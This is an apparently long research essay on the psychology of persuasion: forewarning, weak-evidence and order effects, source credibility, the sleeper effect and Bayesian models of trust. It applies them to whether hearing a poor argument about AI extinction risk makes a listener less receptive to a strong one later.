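A first hearing also works as a kind of warning. The next time the listener hears "AI" and "extinction" together, she knows roughly what the speaker will say and that he wants to convince her. Psychologists call such warnings "forewarning" and have studied them separately from inoculation.

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined experiments in which people learned that a message against their opinion was on its way. People who had received a warning generally resisted the message once it arrived. An earlier meta-analysis by Benoit, which Wood and Quinn set out to extend, covered 12 studies and found an average correlation of r = 0.18 between being warned and resisting. If the warned and unwarned groups are equal in size, a correlation converts to a standardised difference by

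d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

which gives 0.37.

When a topic had little bearing on their own lives, people who had been warned of a persuasive message sometimes moved towards the speaker's position before hearing it. Wood and Quinn suggest that they wanted to avoid seeming gullible, because if they already partly agreed, the message would change their opinion less. This early agreement was shallow, and in some of the experiments Wood and Quinn review, people returned to their original opinion when the experimenter cancelled the message.

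Researchers have offered several explanations for why people resist persuasion after a warning, and they do not apply equally to someone without an opinion. One is that a warned person prepares by rehearsing her own view and thinking of objections to the other. She needs a view and some idea of the subject to do this, and the podcast listener has little of either. Another is reactance, the urge to protect one's freedom when someone tries to restrict it. A person can resent an attempt to persuade her without knowing anything about the topic, so reactance could affect a newcomer as easily as an expert. It should be strongest when the speaker obviously wants to persuade, so a guest whom the host introduces as a campaigner would provoke more of it than an engineer describing her job.

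The experiments in this meta-analysis differ greatly from the lunch. Every message contradicted an opinion that participants already had, and the warning came no more than 15 minutes before the message. Wood and Quinn also left out inoculation studies because they wanted to know what a warning does without any argument attached. Their results make it plausible that people listen defensively when they expect someone to try to persuade them, but include no estimate of how much defensiveness a bad conversation produces a year later.

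### When a weak argument counts against its own conclusion

A weak argument can also immediately lower belief in the claim it supports, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) gives the example of a prosecutor who calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence. The testimony points slightly towards guilt, but a juror may reason that a prosecutor with stronger evidence would have used it, and so think the defendant more likely to be innocent.

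This reasoning makes sense only if the speaker wants to persuade and would choose his best evidence. Barnett and colleagues therefore predicted that weak evidence would backfire only among people who expected the speaker to choose his best. They tested this with a game in which two contestants saw five sticks, each one to nine inches long, that were hidden from a judge. One contestant won money if the judge decided the sticks averaged more than five inches, and the other won it if the judge decided they averaged less. Each could show the judge one stick. Everyone could see and agree on how strong a stick was as evidence, which isn't true of verbal arguments.

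The 723 participants looked at a sample set of sticks measuring two, four, seven, eight and nine inches, and said which one each contestant would show. They then took the judge's place, saw a stick from the first contestant and rated which answer they thought more likely on a slider from 0 to 100, where 50 meant no leaning. Some participants saw weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant who wanted a long average.

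Two thirds of the participants expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these people saw weak evidence, their average rating was 34.7, well below 50, which counted against the contestant. The remaining third, who expected contestants to hold back their best stick, gave an average rating of 50.1, so the weak stick neither hurt nor helped the contestant.

Both groups were reasonable. If the six-inch stick is the longest of the five, the other four are between one and six inches long. Assuming all lengths in that range are equally likely, those four average 3.5 inches, and all five average about 4.0. If the contestant picked the six-inch stick at random, the other four could be anywhere from one to nine inches long, so they would average 5 inches and all five would average about 5.2.

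Barnett and colleagues express this reasoning as a model in which the listener imagines how the speaker chose what to say. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a state of the world w after hearing the message u is

P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w) × P(w)

where P(w) is what the listener believed before and P(u | w) is the chance that this speaker would choose that message if w were true. The second quantity depends on how strongly she thinks he is trying to persuade. When she thinks he isn't trying at all, the model predicts no weak evidence effect. When she thinks he is trying as hard as he can, even an eight-inch stick can count against a long average, since a nine-inch stick would have been better.

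Participants were not randomly assigned to their expectations, so those who expected the strongest stick may have differed from the others in other ways. They were also all told what the strongest possible evidence looked like, whereas a lay listener has no such scale for arguments about AI. She can still judge whether a speaker is likely to know the best case for his view and want to make it. The founder of an organisation that campaigns about AI risk seems more likely to do so than a colleague repeating something he half remembers from a video. If the same reasoning carries over from sticks to arguments, a poor argument from the founder should do more damage than one from the colleague.

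The effect also has less to do with idea inoculation than it first appears. Suppose the listener gives the claim about extinction a 20% chance of being true. She thinks that a strong argument would exist with a probability of 80% if the claim were true and 20% if it were false, and that any serious advocate would use the strong argument if there were one. She then hears an advocate give a weak argument. Her estimate falls to

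(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.06

Later she hears the podcast guest give a strong argument after all. She now knows that one exists, so her estimate becomes

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

Her estimate is now exactly where it would have been if she had heard only the guest. The weak argument had lowered it because she took that argument as a sign that no better one existed, and the guest has shown that one does. The calculation assumes that she listens to the guest and can recognise a strong argument. Someone who thinks the claim has a 6% chance of being true may not bother to listen, in which case her estimate stays low.

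### Which of two messages counts more

The order of two questions or messages can affect people's answers even when neither is weak. White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, cite a Gallup poll about the honesty of Bill Clinton and Al Gore. When respondents heard the question about Clinton first, 50% called him honest and 68% called Gore honest. When they heard the question about Gore first, the figures were 57% for Clinton and 60% for Gore, a gap of three points instead of 18.

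Psychologists call it primacy when the first of several persuasive messages has more influence, and recency when the last does. Idea inoculation is a claim about primacy, since the first hearing of an idea is supposed to affect how people respond to the second.

Miller and Campbell showed in 1959 that timing can give the advantage to either the first or the second of two opposing arguments. They gave people the two sides of a lawsuit over damages and varied the gaps between the first side, the second side and the verdict. When people heard both sides in one sitting and gave their verdict a week later, the first side had the advantage. When they heard the sides a week apart and gave their verdict straight after the second, the second side had the advantage. Forgetting explains the difference fairly well, because in the latter case people had forgotten more of the first side than of the second,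 which they had just heard.

The podcast listener is in the position that favoured recency, because the lunch was long ago and she judges the guest's argument as she hears it. If she had heard both versions on the same afternoon and thought about them again a week later, the first might have influenced her more. However, Miller and Campbell used opposing cases, not a poor and a good case for the same conclusion.

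According to *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, some later studies find primacy and others recency, and it is not entirely clear which features of the experiments explain the difference. Many researchers attribute primacy to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information in line with what one already thinks. If they are right, a first message has an advantage only if it leaves the listener with an opinion. The bias would affect a listener who went home convinced that fear of AI is silly much more than one who laughed and forgot about the message.

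Later evidence can carry more weight even when there is no speaker. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* (2022), participants watched beads come out of a hidden box and estimated how likely it was to be one of two boxes rather than the other. Some sequences had most of the evidence for one box early, and others had the same beads in reverse order. After eight beads, participants gave that box higher estimates when the evidence for it had come late. The order carried no information, so the estimates should have been the same.

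### A model of changing one's mind in steps

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) tries to bring these results under one description. White and colleagues restate its main equation as

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ is the person's opinion after k pieces of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The term s(xₖ) is how strongly the latest piece supports the claim when taken alone, R is the reference point with which the person compares it, and wₖ is the weight she gives to the difference. The weight depends on her current opinion:

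wₖ = α × Sₖ₋₁ if s(xₖ) ≤ R

wₖ = β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁) if s(xₖ) > R

α and β, her sensitivity to unfavourable and favourable evidence respectively, also lie between 0 and 1. A favourable argument raises a low opinion more than a high one, because a low opinion has more room to rise. The reverse holds for an unfavourable argument, which lowers a high opinion more than a low one.

In the adding version of the model, R is zero, so any argument with some merit raises the opinion a little. In the averaging version, R is the current opinion, so an argument weaker than that opinion lowers it. According to White and colleagues, Hogarth and Einhorn suggest averaging for making estimates and adding for evaluating a hypothesis. Saying how likely extinction is means giving an estimate, so averaging probably fits better here.

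Now let the listener start with an opinion of 0.20. The colleague's argument has a strength of 0.10 and the guest's has 0.80, and she is fully sensitive to both kinds of evidence (α = β = 1). In the adding version, the weak argument raises her opinion to

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28

and the strong argument then raises it to

0.28 + 0.72 × 0.80 = 0.856

In the averaging version, the weak argument lowers her opinion to

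0.20 + 0.20 × (0.10 − 0.20) = 0.18

and the strong one brings it up to

0.18 + 0.82 × (0.80 − 0.18) = 0.688

The same steps give her opinion for the other possible sequences:

| What she hears | Adding | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Weak argument only | 0.280 | 0.180 |
| Strong argument only | 0.840 | 0.680 |
| Weak, then strong | 0.856 | 0.688 |
| Strong, then weak | 0.856 | 0.286 |

In both versions, she ends up slightly more convinced if she has heard the weak argument first. With adding, this is because both arguments add support. With averaging, the weak argument lowers her opinion, but this makes the strong argument look better by contrast and leaves it more room to raise her opinion. The gain from this contrast is slightly larger than the initial loss.

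The averaging result depends on the sensitivity. If β is 0.5, she reaches 0.434 after both arguments and 0.440 after the strong one alone, so the weak argument has done some harm. In this example the harm disappears once β exceeds about 0.70. Below that, it is at most 0.02, the size of the original drop, because the strong argument recovers some of the loss unless she is completely insensitive to it. White and colleagues set both sensitivities to 1 without measuring them, for practical reasons and because earlier researchers had done so.

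The averaging column also shows a risk that idea inoculation leaves out. In this model, if a listener finds the guest convincing and then hears her colleague's weaker version, her opinion falls from 0.68 to 0.286, and she loses most of what she had gained. The drop looks unrealistically large, since people can usually remember the better argument, but its direction agrees with experiments on recency.

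Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, summarise the model as predicting strong recency for mixed evidence and no effect of order when all the evidence points the same way. The adding version makes the second prediction easy to see. With full sensitivity, each favourable argument removes a fixed share of the remaining doubt, and the final opinion in the example is

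1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.80) = 0.856

The order of the last two factors does not change the product. For mixed evidence, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments that found the predicted recency effect. The effect was larger when the pieces of evidence differed more in strength, and it persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task.

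The model gives little support to the idea that a weak first version spoils a strong second one. It predicts substantial harm only if we assume that the first hearing makes the listener less sensitive to the second. In the averaging version, a fall in β from 1 to 0.98 is enough to cancel the small benefit of having heard the weak argument. A fall to 0.9 leaves her at 0.638, compared with 0.68 if she had heard only the guest, and halving β leaves her at 0.434. The equations don't produce such a fall, so its cause must lie outside the model.

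One possible explanation is counterarguing. At lunch the listener may have worked out that computers cannot hate, and she may apply the same objection to the guest's argument although he never mentioned hatred. McGuire's experiments suggest that a refutation learned earlier can protect people against new arguments too, at least when it defends something they believe.

A weak first version may also lead people to give the stronger one less attention. In Chaiken's account of persuasion, people stop examining a message once they feel confident enough in their judgment. A listener who recognises the topic may feel that confidence at once, assume the guest is making her colleague's argument, and stop listening. The listener would then have a sound objection to the colleague's argument, which the guest isn't making. This seems close to what people on LessWrong have in mind. Neither the order experiments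 nor the stick contest could have detected it, because participants had to attend to everything they were shown.

### A trial that nobody seems to have run

In 2021 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do good as effectively as possible, proposed a direct test. Student volunteers would first say how much they agreed with some of the movement's main ideas. They would then hear a talk on those ideas by either a highly rated or a poorly rated speaker, or a talk on an unrelated subject. Two weeks later, the experimenters would divide each group among the same three kinds of talk. The students would report their opinions after each talk.

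The most important comparison is between two of the nine groups. Both hear the good speaker in the second session, but in the first session one hears the poor speaker and the other hears about something unrelated. If idea inoculation is real, the group that heard the poor speaker first should end up less convinced. The group that hears only the poor speaker would show whether a bad talk lowers agreement by itself.

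Nobody appears to have published such a trial on effective altruism or AI. AI Impacts, a research group, has tested arguments about AI risk together with counterarguments, but that is closer to McGuire's refutations than to hearing a weak version first. The evidence on idea inoculation therefore consists of anecdotes and experiments designed for other purposes.

The trial would need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about

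n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each group. If the harm were as large as the average benefit of inoculation in the work of Banas and Rains (0.43), 85 people in each group would be enough. For a small effect of 0.2, the number rises to 392. Nine groups of that size would require about 3,500 students, all of whom would have to come back after two weeks. An experimenter who cared only about the main comparison could make do with two groups and fewer than 800 people.

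In this design, a poorly rated speaker may be dull, hard to hear or unpleasant, so a bad result could come from the messenger rather than the garbled argument. A cleaner design would have the same person record a full version and a version with steps missing.

Asking for opinions after the first talk could also distort the result. In what White and colleagues call the evaluation bias, people who see something negative and then something positive rate the second more positively if they have also had to rate the first. The pairs in their earlier experiments included smartphone advertisements and celebrities' faces. In four further experiments, they found the bias in an opinion survey of 868 people from 84 organisations. If it extends to talks, students who rated a poor speaker would rate the good one more favourably two weeks later, though the delay might weaken the effect. Rating the first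 talk would also make students consider whether its claims are true, and judging truth at first exposure reduces the influence of repetition. The simplest remedy is to wait until the end to question half of each group.

Finally, the proposed trial requires every student to hear the second speaker, while outside the laboratory a listener can skip an episode after reading its title. If a weak first version does most of its harm by making people skip or stop listening to later ones, the trial would not detect that harm. An experimenter could measure it by offering the second talk as one of several and recording who picks it and how long they listen.

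## How much the speaker's credibility counts when the hearer has no opinion yet

In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss tested how much the source of a message matters by giving people identical articles attributed to different sources. They attributed an article on atomic submarines either to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The other articles were about antihistamines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Readers gave their opinions immediately afterwards and again four weeks later.

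Kumkale and colleagues later converted the results into standardised differences between readers given the credible source and readers given the less credible one. Immediately after reading, the difference was 0.83 for submarines, 0.45 for steel, 0.38 for antihistamines and 0.03 for cinemas. With 61 readers per topic, only the difference for submarines was statistically significant. Perhaps readers could judge the future of cinemas from their own visits, but few knew anything about nuclear propulsion. Four weeks later, the largest difference was 0.17, and the average had fallen from 0.42 to 0.08.

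Kumkale and colleagues class all four topics as cases of attitude change because they were current issues on which readers probably already had opinions. Experiments on less familiar topics are therefore a better guide to how the podcast listener would respond.

### Forming an opinion and changing one

Kumkale and colleagues' meta-analysis covers 54 data sets from 18 reports. In each experiment, researchers gave some people a message from a credible source and others the same message from a noncredible one, then measured attitudes at least twice. The meta-analysis excludes experiments in which participants did not notice the intended difference in credibility.

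Two coders then classified each data set as attitude formation or attitude change. They chose attitude formation if participants were unlikely to have an opinion on the topic, such as a fictitious product, the platform of a fictitious organisation, or peace talks between two little-known countries. They chose attitude change if the topic was a familiar controversy, such as abortion or gun control, or if the message attacked a truism of the kind McGuire used. The coders agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

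The coders also had to estimate how much participants knew, from the nature of the topic and from remarks in the original reports. They agreed less often here (κ = 0.68). None of the attitude-change experiments concerned a topic on which people knew next to nothing, so Kumkale and colleagues merged low and moderate knowledge into one category. These are their results, without one extreme data set that they excluded:

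| Participants | Advantage of the credible source at once (d, 95% interval) | Advantage later | Data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming an attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 (0.58 to 0.91) | 0.35 (0.19 to 0.50) | 16 |
| Forming an attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) | 0.29 (0.09 to 0.49) | 8 |
| Changing an attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 (0.22 to 0.44) | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.30) | 15 |
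| Changing an attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.33) | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.25) | 14 |

Credibility made the most difference to people who had neither an attitude nor much knowledge. Their effect size of 0.75 was significantly higher than that of each of the other three groups. By the second measurement, on average about two weeks later, it had roughly halved, and the credible speaker's chance of superiority had fallen from about 70% to 60%.

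Kumkale and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that people rely more on a speaker's credibility when they have little else to judge by. Someone who already opposes gun control can consult her own view, whether or not she knows much about the subject. This would explain why knowledge made no significant difference among people with a prior attitude. Someone without an attitude can form one from what she knows, but if she also knows little, the speaker's credibility is one of the few things she can use.

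These results bear on a 1993 dispute. Hamilton, Hunter and Boster argued that the peripheral processes in Petty and Cacioppo's model, such as relying on a speaker's credentials, operate only when people are forming a first opinion. Petty and several colleagues replied that credibility should have its effect whether or not people already have an opinion. Both positions look too strong, since credibility mattered in both situations but about twice as much when people had no opinion yet.

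The rapid fading suggests that many participants used credibility as a shortcut. Sixteen of the data sets included people who read the message without learning who had written it. Their attitudes hardly moved between the two measurements (d = −0.07), so the effect of the arguments lasted, as it did in Chaiken's telephone follow-up. Over a similar interval, the advantage of a credible source shrank by 0.39 among people with no attitude and little knowledge. The fading is not conclusive, though, because someone who had carefully treated a speaker's expertise as evidence could also forget who the speaker was.

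### How far to trust the figure of 0.75

The 16 data sets behind the figure come from six reports, published between 1968 and 1988, with a total of about 650 participants. Seven of the 16 are experiments by Pratkanis and colleagues, who measured attitudes twice in a single session. The later figure of 0.35 therefore combines delays ranging from less than a day to seven weeks.

Nobody randomly assigned participants to have an attitude or to lack one, so the experiments in different rows of the table also differ in other ways. For instance, participants in all eight data sets on attitude formation with high knowledge received the message more than once. Repetition gives people more opportunity to think about the arguments, so it alone could have reduced their reliance on the source.

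As a check, we can look only at data sets with repeated messages. Weighting the individual results by their precision gives an advantage of about 0.67 for people with low or moderate knowledge, against 0.46 for those with high knowledge. But much of that gap comes from one small experiment with a very large effect. Without it, the first figure drops to about 0.53, so the evidence that *knowledge* reduces reliance on the speaker is weak. The difference between people with and without a prior attitude is better supported, because it remains large when both groups heard the message only once (0.78 against 0.27).

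Among people with a prior attitude, a credible source had about the same immediate advantage for topics that affected them (0.33) as for topics that did not (0.31), even though personal relevance should make people concentrate on the arguments. Among people forming an attitude, the advantage for relevant topics was 0.73 and did not fade, but this result comes from two data sets in one dissertation, with both measurements on the same day.

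A more recent experiment had similar results to the older ones. According to *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (2020), Heinbach and colleagues showed people an invented article about superfoods on the website of either the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper, or the tabloid *Bild*. The article changed attitudes more when readers thought it came from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

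### Reminders of who said it

In a small experiment that found a very large effect, Johnson and Watkins (1971) varied how often people received a message. Kumkale and colleagues class its topic as one on which participants had no prior attitude. Over four weeks, the credible source's advantage fell from 1.62 to 0.39 among people who received the message once, but only from 1.38 to 1.29 among those who received it five times. The chance of superiority fell from 87% to 61% after one exposure and stayed above 80% after five.

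Each of the four groups had only 19 people, so the individual figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for the advantage of 1.29, for example, runs from 0.59 to 1.99. The difference in how much the advantage faded is clearer. It shrank by between 0.75 and 1.71 after one exposure, whereas the change after five was between a fall of 0.58 and a rise of 0.41.

In a separate meta-analysis, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) found that people who received a message from a noncredible source barely changed their opinions over the four weeks, whether they had received it once or more than once (d = −0.08 in both cases). After a single exposure, the gap between the noncredible-source and credible-source groups closed mainly because people who had believed a credible source drifted back toward their earlier opinions.

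Repetition could preserve the effect by teaching people the arguments or by reminding them of the speaker. Weber (1972) gave participants a message repeatedly and named the source either 22 times or twice within it. With 22 mentions, the credible source had an advantage of 0.42 after three weeks and 1.11 after seven. With two, the advantage was −0.06 after three weeks and 0.14 after seven. Repeating the message was evidently not enough without frequent reminders of the source, though the rise to 1.11 may be chance because each group had between 14 and 21 people.

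Kelman and Hovland showed in 1953 that a single reminder of the speaker could restore the advantage of a credible source. That advantage was 0.35 at first. Three weeks later, it was 0.02 among participants who got no reminder and 0.75 among those whom the experimenters reminded of the speaker just before asking for their opinions. People therefore still remembered the speaker but did not think of him without a reminder when they answered.

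The effect of a source's credibility may also depend on what people expect to do with the message. In 1982, Hennigan, Cook and Gruder told some participants that they would receive more information on the topic and others that they would have to pass the message on. After delays of two to nine weeks, the credible source still had an advantage of 0.34 to 0.66 among those who had expected more information. Among those who had expected to pass the message on, the advantage had disappeared, and in one group it had reversed (−0.41). Perhaps they concentrated on the content because they expected to repeat it.

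All these experiments measured attitudes, but the source's influence also fades when people judge whether a statement is believable. In *Source memory for advertisements* (2020), 122 participants rated product statements from either an advertisement or a trustworthy product test. The source made a marked difference to their first ratings and a much smaller one when they rated the statements again later.

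A podcast guest who appears once resembles the speaker in the single-exposure condition. His title may make listeners considerably more willing to believe him that day but have little effect a month later. The host's credibility may last longer because every episode reminds listeners of him, though none of these researchers studied that kind of relationship.

### The sleeper effect

A message from a discredited speaker might become more persuasive over time if people stop thinking about the speaker. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield noticed something like this when they studied soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film during the Second World War. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger nine weeks after the showing than five days after. The researchers called this delayed increase the sleeper effect.

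Hovland and his colleagues first thought that people forget the untrustworthy source and remember the argument. But in his experiment with Weiss, readers could still recall the untrustworthy sources weeks later, so the two proposed that the link between the source and the message weakens. On this view, a reader asked where she read about submarines can still name *Pravda*, but when submarines come up in conversation she thinks only of the argument.

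Greenwald, Pratkanis and colleagues offered another explanation after 17 experiments. They found the effect mostly when people learned after the message that its source was untrustworthy. They suggested that a message and a reason to distrust it act like two opposing messages, and that the one people receive first lasts longer.

Researchers distinguish an absolute from a relative sleeper effect. In an absolute effect, people who heard a discredited speaker agree with him more as time passes, and their opinions shift more than those of people who never heard the message. In a relative effect, agreement with the discredited speaker falls less than agreement with the credible one. Hovland and Weiss's results could come from a relative effect alone, since much of the narrowing of the gap between the two sources could be due to readers of the credible source losing confidence in what they had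 read.

Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports. Agreement with discredited messages rose by 0.08 between the first and second measurements, but it rose by the same amount among people who had received no message, so the message didn't cause the rise. Agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21. On average, then, discredited messages became more persuasive over time (the sleeper effect) only relative to credible ones.

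An absolute effect appeared under narrower conditions. Agreement rose by about 0.25 when people learned of the reason for distrust after the message and were also able or motivated to think about the message. Kumkale and Albarracín used three signs of ability and motivation (repetition of the message, personal relevance and prior knowledge), and each gave a similar figure. When people learned of the reason for distrust before the message, agreement did not reliably increase for any of the three signs. The rise was also larger when the reason for distrust had initially cancelled more of the message's influence, because people who agreed with the speaker from the beginning had less room to move towards the speaker's view later.

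The kind of discrediting information mattered as well. Agreement rose by 0.22 when people had read a note saying the message was false, compared with 0.02 when they had learned that its source was untrustworthy. Part of this difference is due to timing, since the notes always came after the message. Even when people learned about the untrustworthy source after the message, the rise was only 0.09, with an interval that includes zero.

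The podcast listener is therefore unlikely to show the absolute effect, because she knows little about the subject and hosts usually introduce the guest first. Among people with low or moderate knowledge who learned after the message why they should distrust its source, agreement rose by just 0.05, which is not a reliable change. The effect is more likely in someone who follows AI closely, thinks hard about a guest's argument and only then reads that he invented his credentials. She may reject the argument that evening but find herself using it a month later.

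The same reasoning applies to warnings on false news stories. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* points out that a reader may see a story again without its warning, for example when a friend shares it, so researchers should test the effect of warnings both immediately and after a delay.

### Same arguments, different label

The experiments behind the figure of 0.75 compare a clearly credible source with a clearly noncredible one, so they do not show whether the first is more persuasive than usual or the second less. Kumkale and Albarracín also compared both with messages that carried no information about the source. Messages from credible sources were no more persuasive than these, presumably because people assume a source is credible unless they learn otherwise. If so, the effect of credibility arises largely because speakers are less persuasive when the audience has reason to doubt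 them.

Recent experiments with labels on AI-written text fit this interpretation. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies: geoengineering research, importing medicines, paying college athletes, or making social media platforms liable for content. They chose these issues because few people have firm views on them. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some participants read that an expert AI model was the author, others that a human policy expert was, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

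Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message, and support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, but the difference was not significant (95% interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more). The increases with the AI label and with no label differed by 0.11 points. The labels also did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was, which is a closer measure of acceptance than policy support.

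The sample was large enough to rule out a standardised difference anywhere near 0.75. With about 530 people per label, the interval's width implies that support after reading varied by about 15 points around what a participant's earlier rating predicted. The largest penalty within the interval (2.89 points) is therefore a standardised difference of about 0.19.

Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it. When Gallegos and colleagues analysed only people who believed what they were told about the author, the penalty for the AI label was 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Among older participants, it was 3.13 points and significant. There may well be a small penalty for AI authorship.

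The study's design limits how far this result can show that speakers don't matter. Both labels described an expert, so neither group had a reason for distrust. The messages also relied on evidence and cited experts in support of the policy, so every reader saw signs of credibility in the text, whatever the label said. A label such as "written by a lobbyist for the industry" would have been a closer counterpart to *Pravda*.

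Earlier studies of AI labels disagree, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). In one experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them, especially if the alternative was a human expert. In another, people disliked vaccine messages more when the messages were labeled as coming from an AI rather than an authority such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In a third, people thought an AI adviser less competent but rated its advice no worse and were just as willing to use it. The results may differ partly because researchers measure different things. Gallegos and colleagues cite evidence that people's ratings of a political message do not necessarily match how much it changes their opinions.

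In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the speaker's label in conversation. Their 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts reject. They then exchanged two rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the belief with facts. Half the participants thought they were talking to an AI, and half to an "expert".

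Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about ten points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about five. Neither the label nor a more human way of writing made a significant difference. A Bayesian analysis favoured a model without these two factors by about 518,000 to one, but the model that included them had six additional terms, so the odds come to only about nine to one for each term.

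Not everyone in the "expert" group believed that the expert was human. In their comments afterwards, 45% clearly did, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people also dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than out of the AI group (42.7%), though the result stayed the same when Boissin and colleagues assumed that the dropouts had not changed their minds. All participants already held the belief that the model argued against. Credibility has its smallest effects on such people, so this experiment is weaker evidence about the podcast listener than the one on policies is.

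Some chatbot studies do suggest that the perceived source matters. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed "despite being perceived as AI", which suggests that this perception made them less effective. Having a reason to suspect bias also seems to matter. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who had received the stronger of two treatments designed to make a model seem biased rated it as less persuasive (d = −0.31). People can trust a source labelled "AI" or "human expert", but signs of bias give them a reason to discount what they hear.

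This suggests that a guest who argues that AI could cause extinction would gain little from a more impressive title if listeners already consider him competent and honest. He would lose much more if the host introduced him as someone who profits from alarm about AI. This inference assumes that he gives arguments listeners can follow, since the model in both label experiments supplied relevant facts in plain language. If he only states his conclusion, listeners have little to judge besides his reputation.

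### From attitudes to behaviour

Suppose a speaker's credibility raises attitudes by 0.35 standard deviations after two weeks, and each standard deviation of attitude raises a behaviour, such as writing to a representative, by 0.4 standard deviations. The effect on behaviour is then 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 standard deviations, or a chance of superiority of about 54%. The effect could be larger if people also act out of respect for the speaker, or smaller if they have no convenient way to act.

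*How Effective Are Credible Sources in Changing Behavior?* (2026), a meta-analysis of research up to June 2024, addresses this question directly. It covers behaviour itself, not attitudes or other precursors, and examines the contexts where credible sources are most effective.

An earlier meta-analysis by Durantini and colleagues (2006) examined campaigns to increase condom use. According to Kumkale and colleagues, experts were generally a sensible choice of messenger. Women and members of ethnic minorities responded much more to experts than to laypeople, but teenagers responded equally to both. The average effect of credibility can therefore be a poor predictor of how a particular audience will respond.

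## How hearers weigh a surprising claim against the person who makes it

In most experiments on credibility, researchers tell people who the speaker is and then measure what they think of the claim. But hearers also use the claim to judge the speaker. If a stranger at a bus stop says that the bus is late, most people believe him. If he says that an eagle has carried it off, their opinion of him changes much more than their beliefs about the bus. Similarly, when a podcast guest says that AI could cause human extinction, the listener can revise both her estimate of the danger and her opinion of the guest.

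David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that testimony deserves belief only because experience shows that witnesses usually tell the truth. If a witness reports something very unlikely, the hearer should compare its unlikelihood with the chance that the witness is lying or mistaken. She should believe in a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

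Hume also mentions an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. The reports were true, but Hume thought the prince reasoned well. The prince knew only a warm climate, so he needed strong testimony before accepting that water turns solid. The podcast listener is in a similar position, because she has never seen a machine more capable than people and her experience gives her little basis for predicting how one would behave.

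Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010) proposed that people have evolved ways of weighing a claim against its source, which they call epistemic vigilance. They argue that if listeners had no protection against lies and mistakes, listening would do them more harm than good, and they would stop. Vigilant hearers assess the speaker's competence and honesty, and compare the claim with what they already believe. When a trusted speaker contradicts a firm belief, the hearer has to become less sure of the belief or trust the speaker less.

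On this account, arguments are useful because they can persuade people who wouldn't take the speaker's word for a claim. The speaker can start from premises they accept and let them check that the conclusion follows. Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, went further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), concluding from research on propaganda, advertising and rumours that people reject true messages more often than they fall for false ones. His conclusion can be reconciled with the illusory truth effect, which mostly involves small changes in how people rate trivia, where they have little reason to be vigilant.

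### A model of belief and trust

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modeled this kind of weighing with probabilities in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). The hearer starts with a probability h that the claim is true and a probability r that the speaker is reliable. A reliable speaker always reports the truth. An unreliable one asserts the claim with probability a, whether or not it is true.

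If the claim is true, the hearer can expect to hear a yes with probability r + (1 − r) × a. If it is false, only an unreliable speaker would say yes, so the probability is (1 − r) × a. By Bayes' rule, her belief in the claim after hearing a yes is

h × [r + (1 − r) × a] / [h × r + (1 − r) × a]

and her trust in the speaker is

h × r / [h × r + (1 − r) × a]

Suppose the podcast listener thinks the extinction claim has a 5% chance of being true (h = 0.05) and the guest has a 50% chance of being reliable (r = 0.5). She also thinks an unreliable guest would be as likely to say yes as no (a = 0.5). When the guest says yes, her belief in the claim rises to about 0.14 and her trust in the guest falls to about 0.09.

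It makes sense for her to trust the guest less and yet believe his claim more. Suppose there are 2,000 cases like this one, and the claim is true in 100 of them. Half the speakers are reliable, and 50 of them say yes, because the claim is true in 50 of their cases. Of the 1,000 unreliable speakers, 500 say yes, and 25 of these happen to be right. So 550 speakers say yes, of whom 75 are right and 50 are reliable. Hearing a yes therefore raises the probability that the claim is true from 5% to 14%, and lowers the probability that the speaker is reliable from 50% to 9%.

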